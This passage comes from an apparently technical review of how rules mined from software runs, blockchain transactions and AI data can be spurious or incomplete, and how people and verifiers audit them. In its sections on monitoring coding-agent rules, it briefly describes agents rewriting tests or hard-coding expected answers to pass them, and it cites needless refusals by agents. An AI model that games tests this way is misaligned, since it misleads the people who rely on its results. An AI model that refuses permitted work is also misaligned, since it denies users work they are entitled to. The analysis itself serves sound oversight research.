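Rules mined from language-model data can also be traced to their evidence. Inverse Constitutional AI, like AgentGuard, keeps that evidence. It records which choices each principle predicted correctly and incorrectly, so an auditor can read the examples.

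Checking whether a system obeys the rules is harder. Dai and Wang's reviewers recorded whether each run was abnormal, not whether the agent obeyed each of the 15 rules. Good behavior also doesn't prove that a rule had any effect. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, replayed five past failures of coding agents with and without the fixes people had added. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not occur even without the fix. This small study covered one person's repository, but it suggests that auditors should also test a system without the rule.

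Monitoring also depends on a judge. A monitor for the rule "do not get around the failure" has to interpret the agent's edits, and if it misinterprets one, it may raise a false alarm or miss a violation.

The rules' omissions are also hard to identify. Reconstruction accuracy is about 65%, so roughly a third of the choices remain unexplained, and the figure doesn't show why. Some may need a principle that nobody found, and others may need a better way to combine the existing ones. People are also inconsistent, so no list of principles could predict all their choices.

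Turning the rules into code where possible can make them easier to check. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that does this for the instruction files people write for coding agents. It converts some instructions into checks on the agent's actions or on the code, and uses a language model to check those that depend on meaning. According to Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, ContextCov's checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

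For the rule about rewriting tests, a program could block any edit to a test file unless the task names that file. That version is precise, and an auditor could check it on every log that records which files changed. But it would stop an agent from fixing a harmless typo in a test. It would also miss an agent that leaves the test alone and writes code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected answer.

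## How often have mined rules proved spurious or incomplete?

A rule can be precise enough for a program to check and still be wrong. The most thorough evidence on how often this happens comes from ordinary software, where researchers have monitored rules in real projects and asked the developers whether the violations were bugs.

### Monitoring rules in 200 Java projects

In *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues gathered 199 rules for correctly using Java's standard library, which provides ready-made components such as lists and data streams. People had written 182 of the rules from the library's documentation, and a miner had inferred the other 17 from recorded program runs. The researchers ran the tests of 200 open-source projects with a monitor that reported every violation.

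The miner produced 223 rules, but the researchers dropped 206 after a brief look. Some were too large to understand, some concerned graphics components that few of the projects used, and others required unrelated operations to happen in a fixed order. The researchers also ignored the alarms from 21 of the handwritten rules, which they considered broken or unable to reveal real bugs.

Two people usually judged each alarm independently, and a third confirmed the apparent bugs. The researchers then sent the developers a report or a proposed fix. Each alarm took a reviewer 4 to 54 minutes, and inspecting and reporting took about 1,200 hours in total.

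| | Handwritten rules | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Alarms inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Too hard to judge | 12 | 10 |
| Real bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
| False alarm rate | 82.81% | 97.89% |
| Rules that found a bug | 11 | 3 |

Developers accepted 76 of the 95 distinct bugs that the researchers reported, rejected three, and had not yet responded to the rest. The mined rules contributed almost nothing to these results. They found four bugs, three of which handwritten rules had already found. In the fourth, a program removed the first item of a list without checking whether the list was empty.

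The worst of the handwritten rules that found any bugs is also the standard teaching example in this field. It concerns iterators, which provide the elements of a collection one at a time. A program can call *hasNext* to check whether any elements are left and *next* to fetch one. The rule says that a program must call *hasNext*, and that the call must return true, before every call to *next*. This prevents the error caused by fetching an element that doesn't exist, but a program can also prevent that error by checking the list's size. Of the rule's alarms that the reviewers could judge, 150 out of 154 were false.

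The miner inferred a similar rule, but its version also forbade two consecutive calls to *hasNext*, which are harmless. The published rates imply that this one rule caused 101 of the 186 false alarms from mined rules.

Three years after the main experiment, Legunsen and colleagues monitored 161 of the handwritten rules in 18 larger and better-tested projects. They inspected all 742 alarms and again found that most were false (84% to 87%, as the paper's totals vary slightly). They left out the mined rules because these had found so few bugs. The false-alarm rate for handwritten rules was therefore similar in a second set of projects, but the 97.89% rate for mined rules comes from a single set of 17 rules by one research group, and other miners could do better or worse.

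### Why published error rates disagree

Legunsen and colleagues also reviewed earlier papers on rule mining, seven of which reported false alarm rates, ranging from 0% to 73.9%. Results for Daikon also vary widely. *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts* (Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer, 2009) examined code in Eiffel, a language whose programmers routinely write rules into their code. It found that, with large test suites, about 90% of the inferred rules were correct on average. In Arvan and colleagues' study of Java programs, however, reviewers judged 76% of Daikon's rules to be false.

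Part of the disagreement is about whether to count incorrect rules or false alarms. Suppose a miner reports ten rules about a finished program. Nine are correct and the program obeys them, so they never raise an alarm. The tenth is wrong and raises a hundred alarms. Every alarm is then false, even though 90% of the rules are correct. Something like this happened in the Java study, where 119 of the 182 handwritten rules never raised an alarm.

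Whether we count alarms or rules can reverse a comparison. Legunsen and colleagues' mined rules did worse than the handwritten ones by alarms but better by rules, since 18% of the mined rules revealed a bug, compared with 6% of the handwritten ones. However, the 18% excludes the 206 mined rules that the researchers had already dropped. Including them lowers the figure to 1.3%.

The number of false rules also depends on the tests, because a false rule remains until a test run violates it. Polikarpova and colleagues got their 90% figure with large test suites, and smaller ones would presumably have left more false rules in place.

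Studies also judge correctness by different standards. Sun, Brown and colleagues, in *Mining Specifications from Documentation Using a Crowd*, count a rule about a Java component as true if breaking it triggers an error or is impossible in Java. Arvan and colleagues' reviewers also considered what the programmers had said they intended, while Legunsen and colleagues left the final decision on reported bugs to the developers. These standards can conflict. One handwritten rule says that a program must lock a shared collection while going through it, so that no other part of the program can change it meanwhile. XStream, a widely used Java library, broke this rule, but its developer didn't consider this a bug and rejected the proposed fix. The documentation already warned users not to run that part of the library in parallel.

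A miner can achieve a high share of correct rules by reporting only obvious ones, so a high share isn't necessarily impressive. Wei, Furia and colleagues (2011) complain in *Inferring Better Contracts* that inferred rules tend to be the simple ones that programmers find easy to write anyway. Meyer (2009) hints at a similar conclusion from the Eiffel study in *Contracts written by people, contracts written by machines*, that people and machines are good at different things.

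The share of correct rules also doesn't show how many true rules a miner missed. Measuring that requires knowing all the true rules, which is feasible only for small components. Sun and colleagues did this for HashSet, a Java component that stores a collection without duplicates. They filled six templates, such as "a always comes before b", with every pair of operations and had three experts judge all 1,014 results. Only 56 were true. SpecForge, one of the best miners at the time, found 26 of those 56 (46.43%).

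No rule of the form "b eventually follows a" was true for HashSet or the two other components in the study, because a program can always stop immediately after a. The rule that a passing test eventually follows every edit fails for the same reason.

### When extra rules hide the fault

Spurious rules waste reviewers' time and can also make an automatic tool less accurate, so we can't simply collect as many rules as possible and let a computer sort through the alarms. *SEMLOC* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the faulty line in a Python function that fails some of its tests. A language model reads the function and the tests, then writes roughly three rules, each attached to a particular place in the code. The system turns the rules into checks and runs the tests. A line gets a high score if the checks attached to it fail mainly in the failing tests.

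For comparison, the researchers replaced the model's rules with invariants that Daikon inferred from the passing tests. On 809 real bugs, the faulty line ranked first in 32.2% of cases with the model's rules and 3.8% with Daikon's, even though Daikon supplied an average of 78 rules per function. In 451 of the 809 functions, the failing tests broke none of Daikon's rules, so those rules provided no evidence of the bug.

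When the researchers added Daikon's rules to the language model's, accuracy fell, because Daikon's rules raised alarms in the wrong places. With gpt-oss-120b, it dropped from 38.4% to 31.1%. GPT-5.5 started at 24.6% and ended at 22.6%. The researchers ran each model only once, so the smaller drop in particular may not be reliable. The comparison also favors the language models, because they had the failing tests and Daikon had only the passing ones. That's fair for judging which rules help with debugging, but it doesn't show that Daikon described the passing runs badly.

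The models' own rules were often wrong. Yang and colleagues tested them on the repaired functions, where a correct rule should hold. Of the rules that failing tests had violated, 51.9% were false for the repaired code. One faulty function calculated a position p as size/2 − 1, which isn't a whole number when the size is odd. The repaired code rounds size/2 down first. One of the model's rules correctly required the rounded value. Another required that p not equal size/2 − 1, which is wrong because the repaired code produces that value whenever the size is even. On the faulty code, 17 failing tests violated the wrong rule and only 9 violated the correct one, so the wrong rule looked like the better evidence.

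### Rules mined from blockchain transactions

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. They are a good test for mined rules because the blockchain keeps a complete public record of how people have used each contract. If a contract checks a rule, it can cancel any transaction that breaks the rule, before money moves. Attackers also look for behavior that the rules don't cover.

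*Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a miner called Trace2Inv. It has 23 templates, based mainly on rules that security auditors and researchers recommend. One requires users to call the contract directly instead of through another contract. Another bars anyone from depositing and withdrawing in the same block (a batch of transactions that the blockchain processes together). Others set limits, taken from past transactions, on prices, amounts or computing effort.

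The researchers tested Trace2Inv on 42 contracts that had been hit by 27 attacks. They inferred rules from 70% of each contract's history and tested them on the rest. One combination of rules blocked 23 of the attacks and 3.99% of legitimate transactions. Another blocked 20 attacks and 0.28% of legitimate transactions. The 23 attacks and the 0.28% appear in the same sentence of the paper's abstract, but no single combination achieved both. The researchers also chose these combinations by comparing many of them on the same 27 attacks, so the chosen combinations would probably do somewhat worse on new attacks.

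The 0.28% is the share of legitimate transactions that the rules block, while the Java study's 97.89% is the share of alarms that are false, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Suppose one transaction in 10,000 is an attack. Rules that block 0.28% of legitimate transactions would then raise about 28 false alarms for every attack, and even if they caught every attack, about 97% of their alarms would be false. This may still be worthwhile when an attack can cost millions, but a false alarm is a real obstacle for the user. Chen and colleagues examined ten legitimate transactions that the 0.28% combination had blocked, and none could have been completed with a simple workaround, such as splitting the amount or trying again later.

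Trace2Inv's templates seem to be an important reason for its success. InvCon+, a more general miner, blocked only 3 of the same attacks. It produced an average of 2,054 rules per contract, and applying them all would have blocked 73.55% of legitimate transactions.

Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, tested for missing rules more directly. For each of 28 attacks, they wrote a rule that would have stopped it. For example, the BEC contract let users send the same amount to several people at once, and calculated the total without checking whether it was too large to store. An attacker sent 2²⁵⁵ units to each of two recipients. The total, 2²⁵⁶, was just beyond the largest number the contract could hold, so it wrapped around to zero and the attacker passed the balance check. The missing rule was that the amount must not exceed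 the largest possible number divided by the number of recipients.

The researchers then checked whether existing tools could find these 28 rules. InvCon+ and its predecessor InvCon, which both mine transaction histories, found none. FLAMES, a language model trained to write such rules from a contract's code, found two. This shows that these miners rarely find the rule a person would write after seeing the attack. The result doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' 20 out of 27, because Bobadilla and colleagues didn't test Trace2Inv and counted only exact matches, even though a different rule could have stopped the same attack.

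People write spurious rules too. Bobadilla and colleagues replayed 108,637 earlier transactions with their own rules in place, and 98.3% had the same result as before. However, one rule that let only a contract's administrators call a function would have blocked 88 of the 93 earlier calls to it. All 88 came from a legitimate bot that ran on a schedule.

### Six causes of bad rules

These failures have a few causes, most of which have also affected rules mined from AI data. The table gives an example of each. "Measured" means researchers observed the problem in an experiment or dataset, and "reasoned" means it follows from an argument or calculation.

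| Cause | Case from software | Case from AI data |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow data | Daikon reported that an array has 7 to 13 elements because every test array did | Measured: a miner that saw only low cliffs in CliffWalking produced a player that won 17 of 50 games with higher ones |
| Accidental correlation | The mined iterator rule forbids calling *hasNext* twice in a row | Measured: a miner inferred from four FrozenLake games that the player may never move up |
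| Faulty demonstrations | In one contract studied by Bobadilla and colleagues, 10 of the 11 earlier calls to a function were exploits | Measured: people on LMArena often preferred unsafe answers to correct refusals |
| Limited rule language | 62% of the 2,181 handwritten rules that Chen and colleagues collected fit none of their templates | Reasoned: a log with only five kinds of event can't distinguish fixing a bug from rewriting the test |
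| Changed conditions | Price limits inferred from past transactions blocked 22.3% of later legitimate ones on average | Reasoned: a safe distance learned from truck drivers is too long for a car |
| Events missing from the data | SpecForge treats a rule as false if the traces contain no evidence for it | Measured: a FrozenLake rule covered two holes, and the player fell into the third |

Faulty demonstrations are especially hard for a miner to handle because they make bad behavior look normal. In the contract with 10 exploits among 11 calls, the right rule was that only an account's owner may use the function on it. Nearly all the calls broke this rule, so a miner that relied on the call history would have had to reject it. This was one of the two rules FLAMES found, perhaps because it reads the code instead of the history. A correct alarm can also be mislabeled as false. Two of the transactions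 that Chen and colleagues first counted as Trace2Inv's false alarms turned out to be real attacks that nobody had reported.

More data doesn't help find rules that the rule language can't express. About half of the 2,181 handwritten rules were specific to one financial service, so no list of general templates could have included them.

Unlike a rule mined from narrow data, a rule that fails because conditions changed may have been right at first. A price limit can fit every transaction for a year and then block every new one once the price moves beyond it. Chen and colleagues recommend updating such limits regularly. Their most successful combinations also depend on the rule that users must call a contract directly. They warned in 2024 that a planned upgrade to the Ethereum blockchain would let attackers bypass that rule completely.

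A bad rule can have several causes. The CliffWalking failure could equally be classified under changed conditions, since the cliffs were higher in the test games than in training. It is more useful for an auditor to ask what would fix a rule than how to classify its failure. More varied examples would help in CliffWalking, whereas the price limit needs regular updates and the five-event log needs to record more detail.

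### What researchers have measured for AI-derived rules

The right-hand column lists measured failures of rules mined from AI data. The measurements come from small games and chatbot comparisons, so they can't be used to estimate how often such rules would fail in a working system.

A few studies give rates. In the robot experiments on inverse logic-constraint learning, an average of 7.8% of the runs that obeyed the learned formulas still broke the true rules. This measures incompleteness directly, but only for four simulated tasks. For coding agents, the closest figure comes from AgentGuard, where 19.3% of runs had needless refusals, which may be partly due to the agent. Yang and colleagues measured a 51.9% failure rate for rules that AI systems wrote, but the models worked from a faulty program and its tests, not from training data.

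Legunsen and colleagues studied hundreds of alarms in real software projects, and the people responsible for those projects decided which ones mattered. There seems to be no similar study of rules mined from agent logs, so for now any estimate of their false alarm rate has to rely on analogy with software.

The iterator rule failed because it didn't account for other ways that programs made sure an element existed. Rule B, which forbids a deploy after an edit until a test passes, could fail in the same way. Many companies have a separate service that runs all the tests before each release. An agent that relied on this service would deploy without a "pass" in its own log, and a monitor for B would raise a false alarm every time.

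The 97.89% false alarm rate probably doesn't carry over to agents, because the share of alarms that are false depends on how often the system misbehaves as well as on the quality of the rules. Suppose a rule raises an alarm in every bad session and in 5% of good ones. If one session in 1,000 is bad, 98% of the alarms are false, but if one in ten is bad, only 31% are. The Java projects were finished programs that passed all their tests, so they had relatively few bugs left to find. The same rule would look much more accurate on an agent that often breaks the rules.

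## Can people tell a good mined rule from a bad one?

Miners can't filter out all spurious rules, so someone has to read the list and decide which to keep. Early evidence on how well people do this was encouraging. Nimmer and Ernst, in *Invariant Inference for Static Checking* (2002), asked 41 programmers to annotate small Java programs with rules until ESC/Java, the static checker behind Houdini, could confirm that the programs would not crash. Some participants started almost from scratch, some had a version of Houdini, and others started with rules inferred by Daikon. Nobody finished the hardest of the three programs within the hour. On the other two, 71% of attempts with either tool succeeded, compared with 36% without one.

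Daikon's wrong rules did little harm in Nimmer and Ernst's study. They ran Daikon on very small test suites, so only 54% and 65% of its suggestions for the two programs were correct. Yet on average 98% of the rules participants ended up with were correct, and starting from Daikon's suggestions made no significant difference to that figure. Most participants said the wrong rules were easy to remove.

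The one exception involved a program that sorted items into groups and linked each item to a "parent". In the smaller test suites, the parent always had a lower number than its child. The textbook diagrams that participants received happened to show the same pattern, so some participants believed the rule and spent time trying to prove it.

### Taking away the checker

ESC/Java helped participants a lot in that experiment by warning them about every rule it could not confirm. In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues tested people without a checker. They gave 30 students in South Korea a printout of a Java class with 84 to 127 rules that Daikon had inferred about it, and asked them to mark each rule as correct or incorrect. The students could assume that the code was right, so they only had to decide whether a rule would always hold, not whether anyone wanted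 it.

They still misjudged between 26.1% and 58.6% of the incorrect rules on average, depending on the program and the university. They also misjudged 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct ones. (The paper's introduction gives 39.8% as the upper figure for correct rules, but its results table supports 31.7%.)

Some of the rules that over 80% of students got wrong concern code that behaves unexpectedly in a rare case. For example, the stack class StackAr has a method that returns the top element, or null if the stack is empty. Daikon inferred that a null result always means an empty stack. This rule is plausible but wrong, because a program can push a null onto the stack and read it back. The students overlooked the same case as the tests, which is worrying if people are supposed to catch what the tests miss.

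### Judging temporal rules

Researchers often describe mined formulas as easy to interpret, but they rarely check. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic. None reported a test with anyone other than their own authors.

Siu and colleagues tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a set of signal temporal logic rules for one team. They had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey the rules. They were right 45% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

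Translating the formulas into English or into decision trees made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. Formula length had no significant effect either, which weakens the argument that miners should search for the smallest formula because people can read it. However, the formulas in the experiment had at least 17 symbols, while rule B has seven, so very short rules may still be easier.

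Participants were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. But approving a rule requires ruling out every losing plan. Participants' bias toward approving rules is a serious problem for an audit, whose main purpose is to find the bad ones. Participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

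In a follow-up, also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether active learning would help. Before calling a rule valid, some participants had to draw three paths that obeyed it and won a similar game. Before calling it invalid, they had to draw one path that obeyed it and lost. This roughly doubled the time the task took but didn't significantly change accuracy, which was 62% for people who drew nothing, 66% for people who drew paths, and 67% for people who also got feedback on whether their paths obeyed the rule. The overall accuracy of 65% isn't clearly better than the earlier 45%, because there were now only two possible answers and guessing would give 50%.

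Hurley and colleagues did not find a significant approval bias, so its size probably depends on the task. But some of the mistakes fit Siu and colleagues' explanation. When a rule was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than people who rejected it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it but missed the losing paths it allowed. One participant described the more promising approach of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

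### A formula to try

Some mistakes come from misreading the logic itself. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students on a logic course and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic. Students got about a quarter of their translations from formulas into English wrong, and researchers got 15% wrong. Translating English into formulas was harder, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers. Since a miner writes the formulas, an auditor mostly needs to read them, but anyone who wants to correct a bad rule also needs to be able to write one.

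One task was to write a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state. Here is a common wrong answer, adapted to say that a coding agent deploys exactly once:

F(deploy ∧ ¬X F deploy)

It asks for a deploy with no later deploy. Does the session (edit, pass, deploy, edit, pass, deploy) satisfy it?

It does, because "eventually" needs only one position that works, and the second deploy has no deploy after it. Every finite session with any deploys has a last one, so this formula only requires the agent to deploy at some point. People who get this wrong seem to read "eventually" as referring to the first deploy. Four of the researchers' answers contained this kind of mistake. A correct version combines "eventually deploy" with rule C, which allows at most one deploy.

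Students also misread *until*. Half of them in one round of the study, and 9 of the 11 in another, forgot that "p until q" requires q to happen. Someone who makes this mistake would see no difference between rule B and the stricter version that uses ordinary *until*.

### Checks written by language models

Programmers often misjudge incorrect assertions even in ordinary code, which they might be expected to judge better than temporal logic. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (July 2026), Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested 86 Python programmers. Each saw ten short functions, each with an assertion (a check on the function's result) written by a language model. The programmers correctly judged 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was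 no higher when they were right.

The largest gap concerned a function that returns a sorted list of the distinct elements two lists share. Of the programmers who saw a correct assertion about it, 92% accepted it, but only 10% recognized that another assertion was incorrect. The incorrect assertion builds the expected answer from the first list without removing duplicates. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two. The bias toward accepting assertions wasn't universal. For a function about matching parentheses, 82% caught the incorrect assertion and only 18% accepted the correct one.

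In Arvan and colleagues' review, 76% of the sampled Daikon rules were false. If reviewers kept 74% of the true rules and 51% of the false ones, about 69% of the rules they kept would be false. Mined rules may be easier or harder to judge than these assertions, but a quick read at this level of accuracy would be a weak filter.

Kaufman and colleagues added plain-English comments to most of the assertions, but even comments that matched the assertion exactly did not significantly improve accuracy. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to significantly lower accuracy than exact ones. They also made programmers more confident than no comment at all (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). An auditor who reads an incomplete English summary beside each formula could therefore judge the formula less accurately but with more confidence.

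The programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who missed it. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. When these programmers judged an assertion incorrect, they had usually worked through an example that broke it, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. They only occasionally looked for such an example when the assertion seemed right.

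### Showing people where rules disagree

If people don't look for the case that breaks a rule, a program can find it for them. Siu and colleagues suggested asking people which of several rules is right instead of whether one rule is right, and showing them example runs. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool, PICK, that does something similar:

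1. The user describes a rule in plain language, and a language model proposes several formal versions, typically about four.
2. PICK finds concrete examples that some versions allow and others forbid, and shows them in pairs.
3. The user accepts or rejects each example. Accepting it counts for every version that allows it and against every version that forbids it. Rejecting it counts only against the versions that allow it.
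4. PICK normally drops a version after two votes against it, and continues until one version with enough support is left, or none.

The same procedure works on mined rules. Suppose the candidates are A (no deploy until some test has passed), B (after every edit, no deploy until a test passes) and the combination of both. An auditor might answer like this:

| Session | Auditor's answer | A | B | A and B |
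|---|---|---|---|---|
| (edit, pass, edit, deploy) | Reject | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| (deploy) | Reject | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
| (edit, pass, edit, fail, deploy) | Reject | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| (fail, deploy) | Reject | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
| (edit, pass, deploy) | Accept | Allows | Allows | Allows |

After four sessions, A and B each have two votes against them, and only the combination is left. The fifth session counts as a vote for it. If A and B had been the only candidates, neither would have survived. That would have been correct, because each allows some untested releases.

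The auditor might instead accept sessions where the agent deploys without editing anything, perhaps because another team has already tested that code. Then B alone would be the right rule. The person who runs the project can probably say easily whether these sessions are acceptable, even if they can't read either formula.

A program can derive these sessions from the formulas, so they don't have to appear in the logs. This solves a problem in the original example, where no recorded session distinguished rule B from its stricter version. An auditor only has to say whether (edit, fail, stop) is acceptable.

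Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on regular expressions, patterns that describe text such as valid dates, and on access-control policies, which state who may read or change what. For each kind of rule, one group of 50 people chose a version from a list and two groups of 50 used PICK, one with the formal versions visible and one with them hidden. The table shows how many people got each problem right.

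| Problem | Choosing from a list | PICK, versions visible | PICK, versions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

PICK did better on all seven problems, and on five of them the improvement was significant for at least one of its groups. The dates problem is especially relevant to auditing because every version was wrong. People with a list could reject them all, but most chose one anyway. In the policy tests, PICK users were two to four times as likely as the others to reject every version, even though one was correct. That is a mistake, but a safer one than adopting a subtly wrong policy.

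Prasad and colleagues also gave PICK to 50 people with no assumed knowledge of temporal logic, who judged traces without seeing any formulas. They ended up with the right formula 56.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% and 44.0% for people trained in the logic who had worked on the same problems in two earlier studies. Most of the advantage came from the "exactly one state" problem. The comparison also favors PICK because its candidates always included a correct formula, while the trained people had to write their own.

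PICK only works for languages in which a program can compare two rules and generate examples that fit one but not the other. It works for LTLf rules like A and B, but not for plain-language rules like AgentGuard's. A language model could propose examples for plain-language rules, but different models often disagree about how such rules apply. For rules about measurements, Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically showing people runs that barely satisfy the rule, since these may reveal cases nobody had considered.

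### Would trained auditors do better?

None of these experiments tested trained auditors who knew the project and had plenty of time and good tools. Most participants were students, volunteers or online workers who saw the material for the first time and judged it in a single session. Staats and colleagues' students had 35 or 60 minutes for the whole list, roughly 24 to 42 seconds per rule. Legunsen and colleagues' reviewers spent at least 4 minutes on each alarm.

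More time and better tools would probably help people judge rules, but general experience might not. Neither Staats and colleagues nor Kaufman and colleagues found that more experienced programmers judged rules more accurately. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants.

Auditing a real AI system could also be harder than these tasks. The participants had working code, a written description or a game with a clear way to win, so they knew what counted as correct. None of them judged rules mined from AI training data, which also requires finding out what people want.

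An auditor can't count on having a checker either. Staats and colleagues had hoped to use one to establish which of Daikon's rules were correct. They tried about ten, and every one either lacked usable documentation, could not handle the code or the rules, or did not run. Instead, they ran random tests on each program for 24 hours, and three of them then examined by hand the rules that the tests had not disproved.

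## Can proof or testing show that a trained system obeys a mined rule?

A static checker can prove most of the rules Daikon infers if the programs are small enough. In *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*, Nimmer and Ernst (2002) used Daikon to infer rules for 11 Java programs of 28 to 1,031 lines, excluding comments and blank lines. They inserted the rules into the code and ran the checker ESC/Java, which proved 530 of the 554 (96%). They also edited the rules until ESC/Java could confirm that the programs would not crash. Daikon had supplied 91% of the rules in the final sets.

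The figures depend on good tests. Nimmer and Ernst wrote or extended the tests for ten of the 11 programs, usually in under half an hour each. They often learned from failed proofs what the tests were missing. For example, the original tests for dividing polynomials used no negative numerator except −1, so Daikon reported a rule that ESC/Java could not prove. After they improved the tests, most of the 24 unproved rules were true but beyond what ESC/Java could prove.

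One of the rules ESC/Java did prove, that a StackAr stack never contains a null, is accidental. Presumably Daikon had also reported that callers never push null, and ESC/Java assumed this. The proof is valid, but it rests on an assumption that came from the same narrow tests.

Assumptions can even make a proof useless. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) ran Daikon and Houdini on two sets of Java methods and checked the resulting rules with a newer verifier. Daikon's rules passed for only 28.3% and 24.0% of the methods, far below 96%, partly because a single unprovable rule fails the whole method. Houdini's rules passed for 94.2% and 66.9%. But in 90.7% of the cases where Houdini's verified rules described a method's result, they also required inputs that no valid call provides, so the proof didn't apply to any valid use of the method.

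Misu and colleagues also had language models write rules. Only 35.6% of the 14,934 verified sets of rules accepted at least three quarters of the correct results they were tested on and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. A trained agent can also pass a check trivially, since one that never deploys anything obeys A, B and C.

### What a proof about a trained policy needs

ESC/Java can prove things because Java code has an exact meaning, the rules are formal, and the checker can make definite assumptions about everything outside the code.

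A neural network also has an exact meaning, since it is a long series of simple functions such as multiplication and addition. Rounding complicates this slightly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some inputs broke a rule on one computer but satisfied it on another because the two rounded differently.

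The surroundings are harder to describe. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a test problem in which small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The rule is that the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. In one case, the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second. A verification tool called CORA proved that the rule holds if the pilot always responds with a middling acceleration. With the same networks and rule, CORA found a violation when the assumption was changed to the worst acceleration the model allows.

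That problem at least has equations for how aircraft move, but nobody has equations for the files, tools, websites and people that a coding agent deals with.

Rule B is formal once someone defines what counts as an edit, a pass and a deploy. Because "Do not get around the failure" is not a formal rule, a verifier cannot prove that a system obeys it until someone replaces it with a narrower one.

### Checking every state, or a simpler copy

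If a policy and its surroundings have few enough states, a program can check all of them. This method is known as model checking. Suppose a simple release bot looks only at the last event, and each test may pass or fail. To check rule B, we also record whether the code has changed since the last passing test. Only six combinations can occur:

| Last event | Changed since last pass? | Bot's next action |
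|---|---|---|
| None | No | Edit |
| Edit | Yes | Run the tests |
| Fail | Yes | Edit |
| Pass | No | Deploy |
| Deploy | No | Stop |
| Stop | No | None |

The bot deploys only after the tests pass and while the code is unchanged, so B holds in every possible session, including endless ones in which the tests keep failing. No amount of testing the bot could cover those endless sessions.

A coding agent based on a language model has far too many states to check every one, because its next action can depend on everything in its log. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10^5000 possible logs of just 1,000 tokens.

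One way around this is to copy the network into a simpler model and verify the copy. VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this with a decision tree. It lets the current tree act, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on these records, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. The researchers proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, and that another is stable when balancing a pole on a cart. The trees performed as well as the networks they copied.

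These proofs cover the trees, so they are most useful to someone who deploys the tree and discards the network. If the network stays in use, the proof may not hold for it, even if the tree copies it closely. If the two agree on 99% of steps and disagreements are independent, there is a 63% chance that they disagree at least once in a session of 100 steps, and that one step could be an untested release. The network may then reach states the tree never visits, where the proof gives no assurance. Developers who compress a network after verifying it have a milder version of this problem, since the compressed network may behave differently from the one they verified.

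### Verifying the network itself

Other tools work directly on the network. The user gives a range for each input and a condition on the output, and the tool calculates how large or small each neuron's value can become, layer by layer.

Take a tiny network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) for x between 0 and 2, with the rule that the result is never negative. The first term is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so the result must be between −1 and 2. This doesn't prove the rule, because the calculation ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x. So the tool splits the range in two:

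- For x from 0 to 1, the first term is between 0 and 1 and the second is 0, so the result is between 0 and 1.
- For x from 1 to 2, the first term is between 1 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so the result is between 0 and 2.

Neither range contains a negative number, so the rule holds. A larger network may need an enormous number of splits.

Kaulen and colleagues describe what such tools could do by 2025. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082 others on the competition's main problems. Across the whole competition, the smallest network had 275 parameters (adjustable numbers) and the largest had 138 million. BLOOM-176B, the 2022 language model whose training went wrong unnoticed, has over 1,200 times as many as the largest. The competition's transformers, the type of network used in language models, had only two or three layers. Wooding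 (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced another competition for July 2026, so these limits may have changed.

The kind of property is probably a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. The properties for the largest network are about whether small changes to the pixels of a particular photo can change its label. Rule B would have to hold for every log in which an edit follows the last passing test, and nobody knows how to describe all those logs as ranges of numbers.

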